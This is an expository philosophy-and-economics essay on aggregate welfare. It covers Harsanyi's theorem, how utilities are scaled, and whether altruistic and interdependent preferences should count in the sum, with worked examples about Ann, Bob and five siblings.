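# Whose preferences, and which of them, should count in aggregate welfare

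## What is added up when welfare is aggregated?

Aggregate welfare is a single measure of how well a group of people fares. Economists use such measures to compare policies, and moral philosophers use them to compare outcomes. The usual method is to represent each person's welfare as a number and add the numbers. Utilitarianism is the best-known theory of this kind. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) splits it into three claims: that only people's welfare bears on the value of an outcome (welfarism), that the outcome with the larger total is better (sum-ranking), and that the right act is the one with the best outcome (consequentialism). A measure of aggregate welfare needs only welfarism and sum-ranking, so someone can accept both and still hold that certain acts are wrong whatever they lead to.

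Sen and Williams objected to how much information is lost when welfare is added up. The total does not show who has the welfare or how evenly it is spread. They compared the role of persons in the sum to that of individual petrol tanks in a study of national fuel consumption.

The utilitarians of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries took welfare to mean happiness. Most economists today take it to mean the satisfaction of preferences, which raises a difficulty because people have preferences about each other. For example, a father wants his daughter to thrive, and a jealous colleague wants a rival to fail. Anyone adding up welfare in this sense has to decide whether to count such preferences, and needs a reason either way.

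### From preferences to numbers

A preference ranks one option above another. A ranking of options gives only their order, not the distances between them. Someone who likes bananas best, strawberries next and coconuts least may find strawberries nearly as good as bananas or barely better than coconuts. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use these three fruits to show how choices between gambles supply the distances.

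We give the coconut the number 0 and the banana the number 1. We then offer Ann either a strawberry for certain or a gamble that yields a banana with some probability and a coconut otherwise. She takes the strawberry if the banana is very unlikely, and the gamble if the banana is nearly certain. At some probability in between, she does not mind which she gets. If that probability is 70 per cent, the strawberry's number is 0.7.

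A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. An option's expected number is the sum of its possible outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two options (completeness). If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C (transitivity). Mixing the same chance of a third option into both options does not reverse her preference between them (independence). A small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed (continuity).

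Numbers other than 0 and 1 would have worked equally well. If the coconut gets 20 and the banana 60, the strawberry gets 48, which is still 70 per cent of the way from the coconut to the banana. A fifty-fifty gamble between banana and coconut scores 0.5 on the old scale and 40 on the new one, below the strawberry on both. Multiplying all of an agent's numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the preferences they represent, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. The zero point and the unit are therefore both arbitrary.

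The choice of utility scale does not matter for describing one person's preferences, but it matters when utilities are added across people. Suppose Ann and Bob have a banana and a coconut to share, one fruit each, and each has a scale that runs from 0 for the coconut to 1 for the banana. The total is 1 whoever gets the banana. If we double Bob's numbers, his preferences are unchanged, but the total is now 2 if he gets the banana and 1 if Ann does. The choice of zero point does not cause this problem while the group stays the same, since adding 100 to all of Bob's numbers adds 100 to every total. But to add Ann's and Bob's utilities, we must first decide how many of her units equal one of his, and their separate preferences do not determine that rate.

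### Happiness or satisfied preferences

A utility function of this sort records what an agent prefers, whether or not the agent's reasons include pleasure. The economist John Harsanyi thought this an advantage, and in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) he gave several reasons for dropping happiness as the measure.

People want certain feelings, but they also want certain things to be true. They want actual success and love, and would not accept an illusion of either even if it felt the same. They also want accomplishments, which a happy life may lack. Harsanyi added that pleasure often follows desire. Supporters, for example, enjoy their team's victory because they already wanted the team to win.

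Harsanyi thought that perhaps the most important objection concerned altruism. If people do everything for their own happiness, then parents who make great sacrifices for their children are really serving themselves, which he found absurd. The parents may well be glad to have helped, but their aim was their children's happiness.

This argument works better against a hedonist theory of motivation than against a hedonist theory of welfare. A hedonist can agree that parents want their children's happiness for its own sake and still hold that the parents' own lives go better only as they themselves feel better. Harsanyi needed a further premise to get from what people want to what is good for them, and he had supplied one in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, a 1977 essay that Sen and Williams reprinted. He called it preference autonomy: in deciding what is good or bad for someone,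 "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He built on it a form of preference utilitarianism, which measures a society's welfare by its members' own preferences. In its simplest form, preference utilitarianism says that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. Harsanyi himself applied the test to general rules, holding that an act is right if it conforms to the rule that would do most for social welfare if everybody followed it.

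Harsanyi argued against using happiness as the measure of welfare on the grounds that people care about others for their own sake. This concern also makes each person's utility function depend on other people's lives.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Bentham told his readers to sum welfare, and as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism while taking the summing for granted. By the middle of the twentieth century, economists had largely stopped treating welfare as a sum of measurable utilities, after criticism from Vilfredo Pareto's followers. Harsanyi (1955) took this as his starting point in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, and derived a sum of utilities from premises that those critics could mostly accept.

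He used three axioms:

- Each individual's preferences satisfy the conditions for a utility function.
- The moral ranking of outcomes and gambles satisfies them too.
- The moral ranking obeys the Pareto principle: a change is better if someone prefers it and no one prefers the opposite.

From these it follows that some utility function W represents the moral ranking and has the form

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

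where U₁ to Uₙ are the utility functions of the n individuals and every weight a is a positive number.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how such weak premises yield a sum. Suppose Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, with the coconut still at the bottom of both scales, and suppose two coconuts have a moral value of 0 and two bananas a moral value of 1. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get their favoured fruit or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets their favoured fruit while the other gets a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both gambles, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so both are indifferent between the gambles. The full Pareto principle also covers ties, so it implies that the two gambles are equally good. Because the moral ranking also goes by expected value, half the value of "apple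 and strawberry" must equal half the value of "apple for Ann alone" plus half the value of "strawberry for Bob alone". The value of pleasing both is therefore the value of pleasing Ann plus the value of pleasing Bob. When Bob gets a coconut regardless, only Ann's preferences can affect the moral ranking, so the value of pleasing her is her utility times some fixed weight, and the same holds for Bob.

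The second of those two gambles is certain to leave one person with a coconut while the other enjoys a favourite fruit, and the first never does. People who think equality matters in itself will prefer the first gamble even though neither Ann nor Bob does, so they have to reject the Pareto principle for gambles. Other critics reject independence for the moral ranking. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that when only one of two people can have a good, tossing a coin for it is fairer than handing it to either of them. No ranking by expected value can place the toss above both of its possible outcomes.

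Harsanyi's theorem is mathematically secure. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) reports a mistake in his original proof, but later authors repaired it in several ways. The theorem's conclusion also holds approximately when the Pareto conditions are not met exactly. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) studied rules that break these conditions by no more than a fixed margin, and proved that the group's utility then differs from a weighted sum by at most half that margin.

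Harsanyi gave a second argument for adding up utilities. In the 1977 essay he asked which society a person would choose if they had an equal chance of landing in any position in it. A chooser who maximises expected utility picks the society with the highest average utility. Because the chances are equal, each person's utility gets equal weight, but the chooser still has to put everyone's utilities on one scale before taking the average.

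### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires only that the weights be positive. A ranking that gives Ann's utility a thousand times the weight of Bob's satisfies all three axioms. Harsanyi added a fourth axiom, that the ranking treat individuals symmetrically, but equal weights mean little until someone fixes the units of utility. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on most points but concedes that his premises support at most a weighted utilitarianism. Her statement of the theorem also starts with a fixed, finite population, so the theorem cannot settle who belongs to the group.

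A longer dispute concerns whether the U's measure welfare at all. John Rawls, among others, objected that they only record attitudes to gambling. Harsanyi replied that attitudes to gambling have explanations. A man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 accepts terrible odds, perhaps because he needs $1,000 for the deposit on a car and can easily spare $5. His choice is evidence of how much the $1,000 matters to him.

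Amartya Sen and John Weymark pressed a subtler version of the objection. Suppose that Ann and Bob both put the strawberry at 0.7. Squaring all the numbers gives 0, 0.49 and 1, which rank the fruits in the same order but with different gaps between them. With equal weights, two strawberries have a higher total than a banana and a coconut on the original numbers, 1.4 to 1, but a lower total on the squared ones, 0.98 to 1. Sen and Weymark ask why the numbers drawn from gambles should be the measure of how well Ann and Bob fare. Greaves answers that "well-being" never referred to one definite set of gaps before decision theory offered one, so there was no independent quantity for Harsanyi to have missed. She seems right that the dispute makes little difference to the ranking, since anyone who accepts the axioms and these weights must prefer the two strawberries, whatever they call the total.

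### Self-regarding and total utility

Arguments about gambling do not settle what the U's represent. In the 1977 essay, Harsanyi distinguished a person's moral preferences, which give everyone's interests the same weight, from the personal preferences that guide everyday life. The utility functions in his sum represent personal preferences, but these already include concern for others. He did not take them to be selfish, only to give more weight to a person's own interests, and to those of family and friends, than to those of strangers.

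Self-regarding utility, s, is the part of an agent's utility that concerns only the agent's own life. Total utility, U, represents everything the agent prefers, including what the agent wants for others. Harsanyi's personal preferences correspond to U.

The choice between s and U can change which outcome counts as better. In the example of the single banana and the single coconut, with scales from 0 to 1 and equal weights, suppose that Ann is fond enough of Bob to want him to have the banana. By s, the two ways of sharing tie at 1 each, because each person's own life goes better with the banana. By U, giving it to Bob scores 2 and giving it to Ann scores 0, so the Pareto principle alone favours Bob, whereas by s it does not rank the two. Hostility has the reverse effect. If Ann resents Bob and someone finds a spare banana for him, the gift is a Pareto improvement by s. By U it is not, since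 Ann prefers that he go without, and whether the gift raises aggregate welfare depends on the weights.

Philosophers who want a theory of what makes a person's own life go well usually choose something like s. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, point out that the preferences that lead someone to donate to charity do not seem to be about the donor's own good, so a preference theory of well-being must count only self-regarding preferences. They add that where to draw the line is a subtle matter. If they are right, a total of U's measures how far people get what they want, and only a total of s's measures how well their lives go. The theorem allows either total, because its axioms apply to any set of individual rankings with the right structure, whether they rank what people prefer or what is good for them.

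Harsanyi himself excluded part of U from the sum. He wanted to correct preferences that rest on factual error and leave out sadism, envy, resentment and malice, while keeping people's affection for their families. Counting kindness but not cruelty requires an argument, and counting kindness at all requires another. Preferences may also result from poverty, manipulation or someone's deliberate design, and the axioms do not determine whether such a history should reduce their weight. They also do not determine whose U enters the sum, since the list of individuals has to be complete before the adding can begin.

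## Does caring about others require a utility function defined over theirs?

If Ann cares about Bob, her total utility U must depend on his life in some way. The conditions for a utility function do not specify the way. They require only that Ann's preferences among outcomes be consistent, and a description of an outcome can include Bob's blood pressure, his bank balance or how far he gets what he wants. Economists have mostly written down such concern in one of three forms:

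- Ann cares about particular outcomes in Bob's life, such as his health or income.
- Ann cares about Bob's total utility U, his wishes for other people included.
- Ann cares only about Bob's self-regarding utility s.

Economists call Ann's altruism paternalistic when she cares about particular outcomes for Bob, because what she wants for him depends on her view of what matters. They call it non-paternalistic when she cares about his utility, since she then defers to his view. In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2020) write that one standard approach models people as responding to others' income, wealth or consumption, while part of the literature has them respond to others' payoffs.

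### Three presents for Bob

Suppose Bob has a weak heart, loves climbing and has a daughter about to start university. Ann has some money to spend on him. She can book him a seaside holiday or a climbing trip, or pay his daughter's fees.

| Present | Effect on Bob's heart | Bob's s | Bob's U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside holiday | good | 3 | 3 |
| Climbing trip | bad | 6 | 6 |
| Daughter's fees | none | 0 | 10 |

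If Ann cares about Bob's health, she books the holiday. If she cares about his s, she books the climbing trip. If she cares about his U, she pays the fees.

Suppose now that Ann no longer has the option of paying the fees, and that she thinks climbing is bad for Bob. If she cares about his health, she refuses to pay for the trip. If she cares about his s or his U, she may try to talk him out of climbing, but she books the trip if he still wants to go. So if Ann cares about s, she defers to Bob only about his own life, since she ignores his wish to put his daughter first. Most people who care about someone probably mix these attitudes, and a utility function can include terms for both Bob's health and his U.

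The forms also differ when Ann does not know what Bob wants. She has a reason to ask whether he would rather climb or rest if she cares about his utility, but not if she cares only about his heart. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he prefers climbing, and that the trip he prefers would give him 1 more unit of utility than the other. If she books the climb without asking, he gets the trip he prefers with probability 0.6. Asking first makes this certain, which raises his expected utility by 0.4 units.

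If the present has to be a surprise, Ann must guess what Bob prefers, and the strength of each possible preference matters as well as its probability. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that he prefers the climb and a 0.4 chance that he prefers a restful holiday, but that he would want the holiday three times as much as he would want the climb. The expected gain is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from booking the climb and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from booking the holiday, so Ann should book the holiday even though Bob probably prefers to climb. But this calculation requires putting the utility functions of two possible Bobs on one scale, and Ann can't derive that scale from the functions alone.

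### When two people care about each other's utility

If Bob also cares about Ann's total utility, a loop appears. His utility depends on hers, which depends on his. Leaving the daughter aside, let Ann be person 1 and Bob person 2:

U₁ = s₁ + aU₂

U₂ = s₂ + bU₁

The weight a measures how much Ann cares about Bob's utility, and b how much he cares about hers. To solve the equations, we put the second into the first, which gives U₁ = s₁ + as₂ + abU₁. Collecting the U₁ terms on one side and dividing by 1 − ab, and doing the same for Bob, we get

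U₁ = (s₁ + as₂) / (1 − ab)

U₂ = (s₂ + bs₁) / (1 − ab)

Let a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. Then ab = 0.1, and

U₁ = 1.11s₁ + 0.56s₂

U₂ = 0.22s₁ + 1.11s₂

Ann's own life has a weight of about 1.11 in her utility, rather than 1, because her utility and Bob's each depend partly on the other's. If her life improves by 1, Bob's utility rises by 0.2 because he is pleased for her. His pleasure then pleases her, which adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to her own utility. Further rounds add 0.01, then 0.001, and so on, and the total approaches about 1.11.

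Once the equations are solved, each person's total utility is a function of how the two lives go, and no utility function appears inside another. The economist Paul Samuelson made the same point in 1981. According to Ray and Vohra, he imagined first-order utilities that depend only on a person's own consumption, second-order utilities that depend on everyone's first-order utilities, and third-order utilities that depend on other people's second-order utilities. He stopped there because, if the sequence converges, each person's final utility is a function of the first-order utilities anyway.

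With only Ann and Bob, the loop does not change what Ann prefers. Dividing U₁ by 1.11 gives s₁ + 0.5s₂, which represents the same preferences. She would have this same function if she gave Bob's s₂ a weight of 0.5 and ignored his feelings about her. Her choices between outcomes therefore could not reveal whether she cares about his s₂ or his overall utility.

### When the loop has no sensible solution

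The solution depends on ab being below 1. A gain in Ann's utility affects the other person's utility, which in turn changes Ann's by ab times the original gain. When both weights are positive and ab is below 1, each successive gain is smaller than the last, so the total is finite. When ab is 1 or more, the gains never shrink and the total grows without limit.

If two lovers care about nothing except each other's utility, both weights are 1 and neither s appears, so the equations are U₁ = U₂ and U₂ = U₁. These hold whenever the two utilities are equal, whether both are 7 or both are −1,000, so they give no basis for calling a happy evening better for the lovers than a quarrel. If each lover also has some interest in their own life, the equations become U₁ = s₁ + U₂ and U₂ = s₂ + U₁. Together these imply that s₁ + s₂ = 0, so there is no solution unless s₁ and s₂ happen to cancel out.

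If each lover cares only about the other's self-regarding utility, then U₁ = s₂ and U₂ = s₁. These functions are well defined, and each lover wants the other to have a good life, so their devotion does not cause the problem.

When ab is above 1, the equations have a solution, but it makes no sense. If both weights are 2, then U₁ = −(s₁ + 2s₂)/3. Ann enjoys her own life and loves Bob, yet her utility falls when either life improves. Ray and Vohra discuss such a case and quote the economist David Pearce on the problem. If Ann's enjoyment of her own life drops by 1, Bob's utility should drop by 2, which should lower Ann's by a further 4, and so on without end. No plausible adjustment process leads from there to the solution.

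Two people can each care more about the other's life than about their own. Suppose that a lifeboat has one seat left and that Ann and Bob each want the other to have it. If s is a person's self-regarding utility and U is their total utility, Ann's preferences are U₁ = s₁ + 2s₂ and Bob's are U₂ = s₂ + 2s₁, which are consistent and easy to understand. To express Ann's preferences as concern for Bob's total utility, we have to write U₁ = −3s₁ + 2U₂, and likewise for Bob. The negative coefficient implies that Ann wants her own life to go badly, but she would gladly take a second seat if there were one. Concern for others' total utility is therefore a poor candidate for the basic form of altruism, since it misdescribes people who care more about each other than about themselves.

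Hostility fits into the same equations as a negative weight. If Ann loves Bob and he hates her, the product of their weights, ab, is negative and so below 1. The solution then always has the right signs, but it may be unstable. In *Affective interdependence and welfare*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023) study what happens if people start with slightly wrong beliefs about each other's utility and keep revising them. In the two-person case, each full round of revision multiplies the error by ab, so beliefs settle only if ab lies between −1 and 1. If ab is −2, the error doubles and changes sign every round.

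Nonlinear equations can also have several solutions. Ray and Vohra borrow an example in which each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Both utilities could be 0 or both could be 1, so the same two people could do the same things and be either happy or miserable. That isn't an absurd description of a couple, but it means that what they do doesn't determine their utilities, so the description of an outcome would have to include their shared mood as well.

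### Larger groups

For a group of any size, let U be the list of everyone's total utilities and s the list of their self-regarding utilities. Let A be the table of weights, with the weight that person i puts on person j's utility in row i and column j, and zeros on the diagonal. Then

U = s + AU, so (I − A)U = s, and U = (I − A)⁻¹s

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For Ann and Bob, the rows of I − A are (1, −a) and (−b, 1), and its determinant is 1 − ab. The inverse exists whenever the determinant is not zero. In a larger group, Heifetz and colleagues require a positive determinant for the group as a whole and for every smaller group within it. They call this condition non-reinforcing mutual affection. If everyone's beliefs about utility levels shift away from the correct ones, then at least one person's resulting utility does not bear out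 the shift.

In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) asked when a system in which people's utilities depend on one another's gives each person a unique utility function over allocations of goods. He used the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to analyse well-behaved systems, in which the units of utility can be chosen so that the weights each person puts on everyone else's utility add up to less than 1.

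With a third person, it starts to matter whether people care about U or s. Suppose Ann and Cleo are close friends, with the weights that Ann and Bob had before, so that Ann's solved utility is 1.11 times her own s plus 0.56 times Cleo's. Bob puts a weight of 0.5 on Ann's U, and nobody puts any weight on his. Bob's solved utility is then

U(Bob) = s(Bob) + 0.56s(Ann) + 0.28s(Cleo)

Bob cares about Ann's utility, which depends partly on Cleo's, so he has acquired a concern for Cleo even though he may never have heard of her. If he cared instead about how well Ann's own life goes (her s), his weight on Cleo would be zero. If he then learned that Cleo was ill, he would have reason to help her only insofar as worry was making Ann's own life worse.

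Heifetz and colleagues use a case with this structure to warn against reading too much into solved utilities. The solved function represents Bob as tracing Ann's friendships and calculating how Cleo's fortunes affect him, whereas the original equation represents him only as glad when Ann is doing well. Both give the same numbers, but the original may describe Bob better.

### Is mutual concern efficient?

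Economists have used these models to study whether people who love or hate each other reach Pareto efficient outcomes. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative would raise someone's utility without lowering anyone else's. When one person's fortunes affect another's, individual choices usually lead to inefficient outcomes. A standard example is a factory owner who ignores the smoke blowing over a neighbour's laundry.

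Ray and Vohra found an exception in a model where each person's utility depends only on their own action and other people's utility levels. They assume that utilities respond continuously to one another, that they stay within bounds, and that each combination of actions determines exactly one set of utility levels. The last two assumptions must also hold when some people's utilities are kept fixed. Under these conditions, every Nash equilibrium (a combination of actions in which nobody could gain by changing their own action alone) is Pareto efficient. The result holds for love, hate and any mixture of the two.

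The linear case shows why. Ann's action directly affects only her own life, so she does best by making s₁ as high as possible, and Bob does the same with s₂. If they love each other, no other choices would make either of them better off. If they hate each other mildly, with weights of −0.5, then U₁ = 1.33s₁ − 0.67s₂ and U₂ = 1.33s₂ − 0.67s₁. Ann would like Bob's life to go worse, but if both lives get worse by 1, each one's utility falls by 0.67. No combination of losses benefits them both.

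The result fails when the hatred is stronger. Ray and Vohra give an example, which they credit to Bergstrom, of two enemies called Hatfield and McCoy. Each enjoys whiskey, up to a maximum of 1 unit, and puts a weight of −2 on the other's utility. Here ab = 4, and solving for the two utilities gives each man two thirds of the other's whiskey minus one third of his own. Both therefore abstain and get a utility of 0, although each would get one third if both drank the full unit.

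Ray and Vohra do not claim that equilibria are usually efficient. The best-known game with an inefficient equilibrium is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Ray and Vohra show that even this game can be rewritten so that each player's payoff depends only on their own action and the other's payoff. But any such rewriting violates one of Ray and Vohra's conditions, so those conditions exclude a great deal.

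Heifetz and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. In their model, people take each other's utility levels as given, without working out how their own choices would change those levels, and the only requirement is that these beliefs turn out to be correct. If utilities vary smoothly and mutual affection is non-reinforcing, the resulting equilibrium is efficient, even if the equations linking people's utilities have no solution for some actions that people could have taken but didn't.

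They point out that in the two-person linear case they need only ab < 1, whereas Ray and Vohra's bound requires both a and b to lie between −1 and 1. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the size of a weight depends on the units. Weights of 2 and 0.25 violate the stricter condition, but if we triple all of Bob's utility numbers, the same preferences have weights of 0.67 and 0.75, which satisfy it. Once we allow for such rescaling, the new condition adds only cases in the two-person linear case where one person loves the other and is hated in return, strongly enough that ab is −1 or lower.

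### Gifts and scarce goods

Kenneth Arrow (1981) and Pearce (2008) had concluded that even pure love does not in general lead to efficient outcomes. Arrow studied gifts among more than two people, and Pearce studied generations who share a cake. Heifetz and colleagues reconcile these findings with the efficiency theorem. In the theorem, Ann's action can affect Bob only through her own utility. But a gift changes the recipient's circumstances directly, and when one generation eats a slice of cake, less is left for the next.

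Love can fail to produce enough gifts. Suppose Ann and Bob each put a weight of 0.6 on Cleo's utility and none on each other's, and each can give up 1 unit of their own s to raise Cleo's by 1. Giving changes Ann's utility by −1 + 0.6 = −0.4 whether or not Bob gives, so she does not give, and the same goes for Bob. But if both gave, Cleo would gain 2 and each giver's utility would change by −1 + 1.2 = +0.2, so all three would be better off. This problem arises without any loop of concern, since Cleo does not care about Ann or Bob.

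Markets can have a similar problem. Heifetz and colleagues adapt Bergstrom's example of Romeo and Juliet, who each start with one plate of spaghetti and some money. Romeo puts a weight of 2 on Juliet's utility and she puts a weight of 0.25 on his, so ab is 0.5. In the market, each person chooses only their own consumption, and both keep their plate. Ignoring money, Romeo's utility is 6 and Juliet's is 2.5. If a planner moved about 0.7 of a plate from Romeo to Juliet, his utility would rise to about 6.3 and hers to about 2.9. Romeo would like to feed Juliet, but he can't when he can buy only for himself. Allowing gifts would help this couple, but Ray and Vohra note from earlier work on markets that gifts may not be enough in general.

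The planner's transfer is an improvement when measured by U but not by s, because it leaves Romeo with less to eat. The efficiency theorems use total utility, U, to measure everyone's position. Someone who thinks only s measures how well a life goes can therefore accept the mathematics and still deny that an efficient outcome in this sense is good for the people in it.

The 2023 version of the paper left open when a market with mutual affection is efficient, but Heifetz and colleagues give a partial answer in a revision dated January 2026. Suppose two people divide a single good and each gets logarithmic utility from their own share, so each extra bit is worth less as the share grows. If the shares are equal, the division is efficient as long as neither person puts a weight above 1 on the other's utility. If one person holds nine tenths of the good, that person would want to give some away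 once their weight on the other exceeds one ninth. Mild affection can therefore make an unequal division inefficient, since both people would prefer a transfer. For larger markets, the revision shows that efficiency holds if a small gain in anyone's utility is worth more, in money, than its effect on all those who care about that person. The revision also reports that Heifetz has extended the efficiency theorem to people who act one after another, again without scarcity.

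### Deferring to whatever others want

Caring about others does not require a utility function defined over theirs. Ann can care about Bob's health, or about his self-regarding utility, without referring to his total utility. If their total utilities do depend on each other, and this loop has a single solution, each total utility can be written as a function of how people's lives go. Where the loop has no solution, as with the two lovers, their concern for each other can't be described in terms of total utility but is easy to describe in terms of self-regarding utility.

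Referring to Bob's utility in Ann's utility function is useful when his wants are unknown or may change. Suppose her function instead assigns a high number to Bob's going climbing. If he gives up climbing next year and joins a choir, she will still want him to climb, whereas if her function referred to his utility, she would want to support his singing. We could still write her concern as a function of outcomes, but the outcomes would have to include facts about Bob's preferences, such as "Bob goes climbing and wants to". His utility function would then still be part of what Ann cares about, described differently.

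This kind of deference needs a common scale. If we double all of Bob's utility numbers, Ann's weight on him must fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and his weight on her must rise from 0.2 to 0.4 to keep both people's preferences the same. The product of the weights is still 0.1, so the condition on ab does not depend on the units. Bergstrom identified all such changes that preserve everyone's preferences over allocations.

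If Ann knows what Bob wants, she can set her weight on his utility by deciding how much of her own comfort she would give up for his climbing trip. But if she means to defer to whatever he turns out to want, her weight has to apply to utility functions she has not yet seen, so she needs a normalisation rule that puts every function Bob might have on the same scale as her own. She would not need this rule if she cared only about his health, because she could weigh that directly against her comfort.

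## Does counting altruistic preferences count some people twice?

Suppose we measure Ann and Bob's aggregate welfare by adding up their total utilities. With the weights they had earlier, 0.5 for her concern for him and 0.2 for his concern for her, the two solved functions add up to

U₁ + U₂ = 1.33s₁ + 1.67s₂

Double counting occurs when one person's good gets extra weight in a sum because other people also want it. Ann and Bob each want the other's life to go well, but Ann's preference is stronger. An improvement in either life raises both people's utility, and Ann's stronger preference gives Bob's life 25 per cent more weight than hers, even though each person's total utility enters the sum only once.

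The imbalance would remain without the loop in their concern. If they kept their weights but applied them to each other's s, the sum would be 1.2s₁ + 1.5s₂, whose coefficients have the same ratio as before.

### How caring lowers a person's weight

Suppose there is one spare concert ticket, worth 1 unit of s to whoever uses it. By the solved functions, if Ann gets it, her total utility U rises by 1.11 and Bob's by 0.22, a total of 1.33. If Bob gets it, hers rises by 0.56 and his by 1.11, a total of 1.67. The sum of s rises by 1 either way, but the sum of U rises more if Bob gets the ticket. Ann would rather have it herself, since 1.11 is more than 0.56, but the sum of U favours Bob because she cares more about him than he does about her.

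A defender of total utility can reply that Bob should get the ticket. Whoever misses the concert gets some consolation from the other's enjoyment, and Ann would get more than Bob. If the aim is to satisfy preferences as far as possible, we should worry less about someone whose preferences are partly satisfied when we help others. This explains why the total is higher when Bob goes. But Ann may still have a complaint, because she gets only half of what she would have got from going herself.

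The effect is easier to see in a larger family. Take five siblings. The eldest puts a weight of 0.2 on the total utility of each of the others, while each of the other four puts 0.1 on everyone else's. We can find the weights in the total without solving all five equations. An extra unit in someone's own life counts once directly. It also pleases each person who cares about them, and this has the same effect on the total as a small improvement in that person's own life. If e is the weight on the eldest's life and y the weight on each of the others', then

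e = 1 + 4 × 0.1y

y = 1 + 0.2e + 3 × 0.1y

which gives e ≈ 1.77 and y ≈ 1.94. If the eldest had cared as little as the rest, all five weights would have been 1.67. Her extra concern raises everyone's weight, her own included, but it raises her siblings' weights more. If she had cared about nobody, her own life would have had a weight of 1.57 and each of theirs 1.43. The most selfish member of the family would then have had the largest claim on everyone's help.

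One remedy is to add up only self-regarding utilities, so that each sibling's life has a weight of 1. The case for it rests partly on incentives. If utilitarianism is a coalition that everyone is invited to join, its terms should not penalise people for having been generous before they joined. People who knew that altruistic preferences were counted would also have a reason to hide or suppress their concern for others.

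The incentive argument is a weak guide to what welfare is. A bad incentive is a reason to be careful about which questions we ask people and how we use their answers, but it has no bearing on whether Ann's preferences are better satisfied. Someone who thinks that satisfying preferences matters for its own sake can accept the lower weight on the eldest and deal with the incentives separately. The remedy also has a drawback. If the eldest cares about a brother, she probably cares about the people he cares about, and a sum of s's leaves out what both of them want for those people.

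Another remedy gives each person the same fixed amount of influence to divide among all the lives they care about. Ann cares about herself and Bob in the ratio 2 to 1, so she would give 0.67 to her own life and 0.33 to his. Bob's ratio is 5 to 1, so he would give 0.83 to his own life and 0.17 to hers. The weights then add up to 0.83 for Ann and 1.17 for Bob, which is more unequal than before. This remedy gives equal weights when people give each other equal shares of their influence. But a teenager who gives half of his to someone who barely knows him halves the weight of his own life.

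### Gandhi and Bundy

Counting only s might seem unfair to altruists in a different way. Critics of preference utilitarianism already complain that it gives Gandhi's preferences no more weight than those of the serial killer Ted Bundy. If we count only s, Gandhi seems to do even worse, because much of what he wants, including the part that people most admire, is left out of the sum. If we assume that Bundy wants things only for himself, all his preferences still count.

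But Gandhi may well prefer this arrangement. Suppose he cares about Bundy's life as much as his own, so that his total utility is s(Gandhi) + s(Bundy). This is the sum of the two self-regarding utilities, so Gandhi most prefers the outcome that maximises it. The sum of their total utilities is s(Gandhi) + 2s(Bundy), which gives Bundy more weight than Gandhi thinks he should have.

Suppose Gandhi and Bundy share ten bowls of rice, and each man's s is the square root of the number of bowls he eats. The sum of s's is highest when they get five each, which gives Gandhi a total utility of 4.47. The sum of U's is highest when Gandhi gets two and Bundy gets eight, which gives Gandhi a total utility of 4.24. Counting Gandhi's altruism therefore makes him worse off by his own standards and helps only Bundy.

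Ann is in a similar position. She would give Bob's life half the weight of her own, and equal weights are closer to that than weights of 1.33 and 1.67 are.

The reply fails if Gandhi wants something for Bundy that Bundy does not want for himself, such as spiritual salvation. That wish appears in nobody's s, so a sum of s's leaves it out, and Gandhi could do better by his own standards if we counted his total utility. Altruists therefore lose little or nothing when we leave out their altruism if they want other people's lives to go well by those people's own standards, but they can lose a good deal if their concern is paternalistic.

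A preference utilitarian may still find s a strange thing to add up. Gandhi's s does not represent what he prefers, and he would not act on it, whereas part of the appeal of preference utilitarianism was that it took people's wants as they are. The reason for adding up s's has to be instead that they measure how well people's lives go.

### Weights that make every life count equally

We can also keep total utilities in the sum and change their weights until every life counts equally. Ann and Bob's original equations, rearranged, are

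s₁ = U₁ − 0.5U₂

s₂ = U₂ − 0.2U₁

and adding them gives

s₁ + s₂ = 0.8U₁ + 0.5U₂

The weight on each person's total utility is 1 minus the care that person receives. Bob receives 0.5 from Ann, so his weight is 0.5, and Ann receives 0.2, so hers is 0.8. The same holds in a group of any size. If aᵢⱼ is the weight that person i puts on person j's total utility, then

sum of all s's = sum over j of (1 − Σᵢaᵢⱼ)Uⱼ

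The eldest of the five siblings receives 0.1 from each of the other four, so her total utility gets a weight of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Each of the others receives 0.2 from her and 0.1 from each of the remaining three, so their total utilities each get a weight of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

These weights are positive only while nobody receives more than 1 in total from other people. Many people probably do receive more than that. A child whose two parents each put a weight of 1 on the child's total utility receives 2, so the child's total utility gets a weight of −1. If the child's total utility rises by 1 while the parents' total utilities stay the same, each parent's own life must have got worse by 1 to offset their gladness for the child. The child's own life has improved by only 1, so the three lives taken together are worse by 1.

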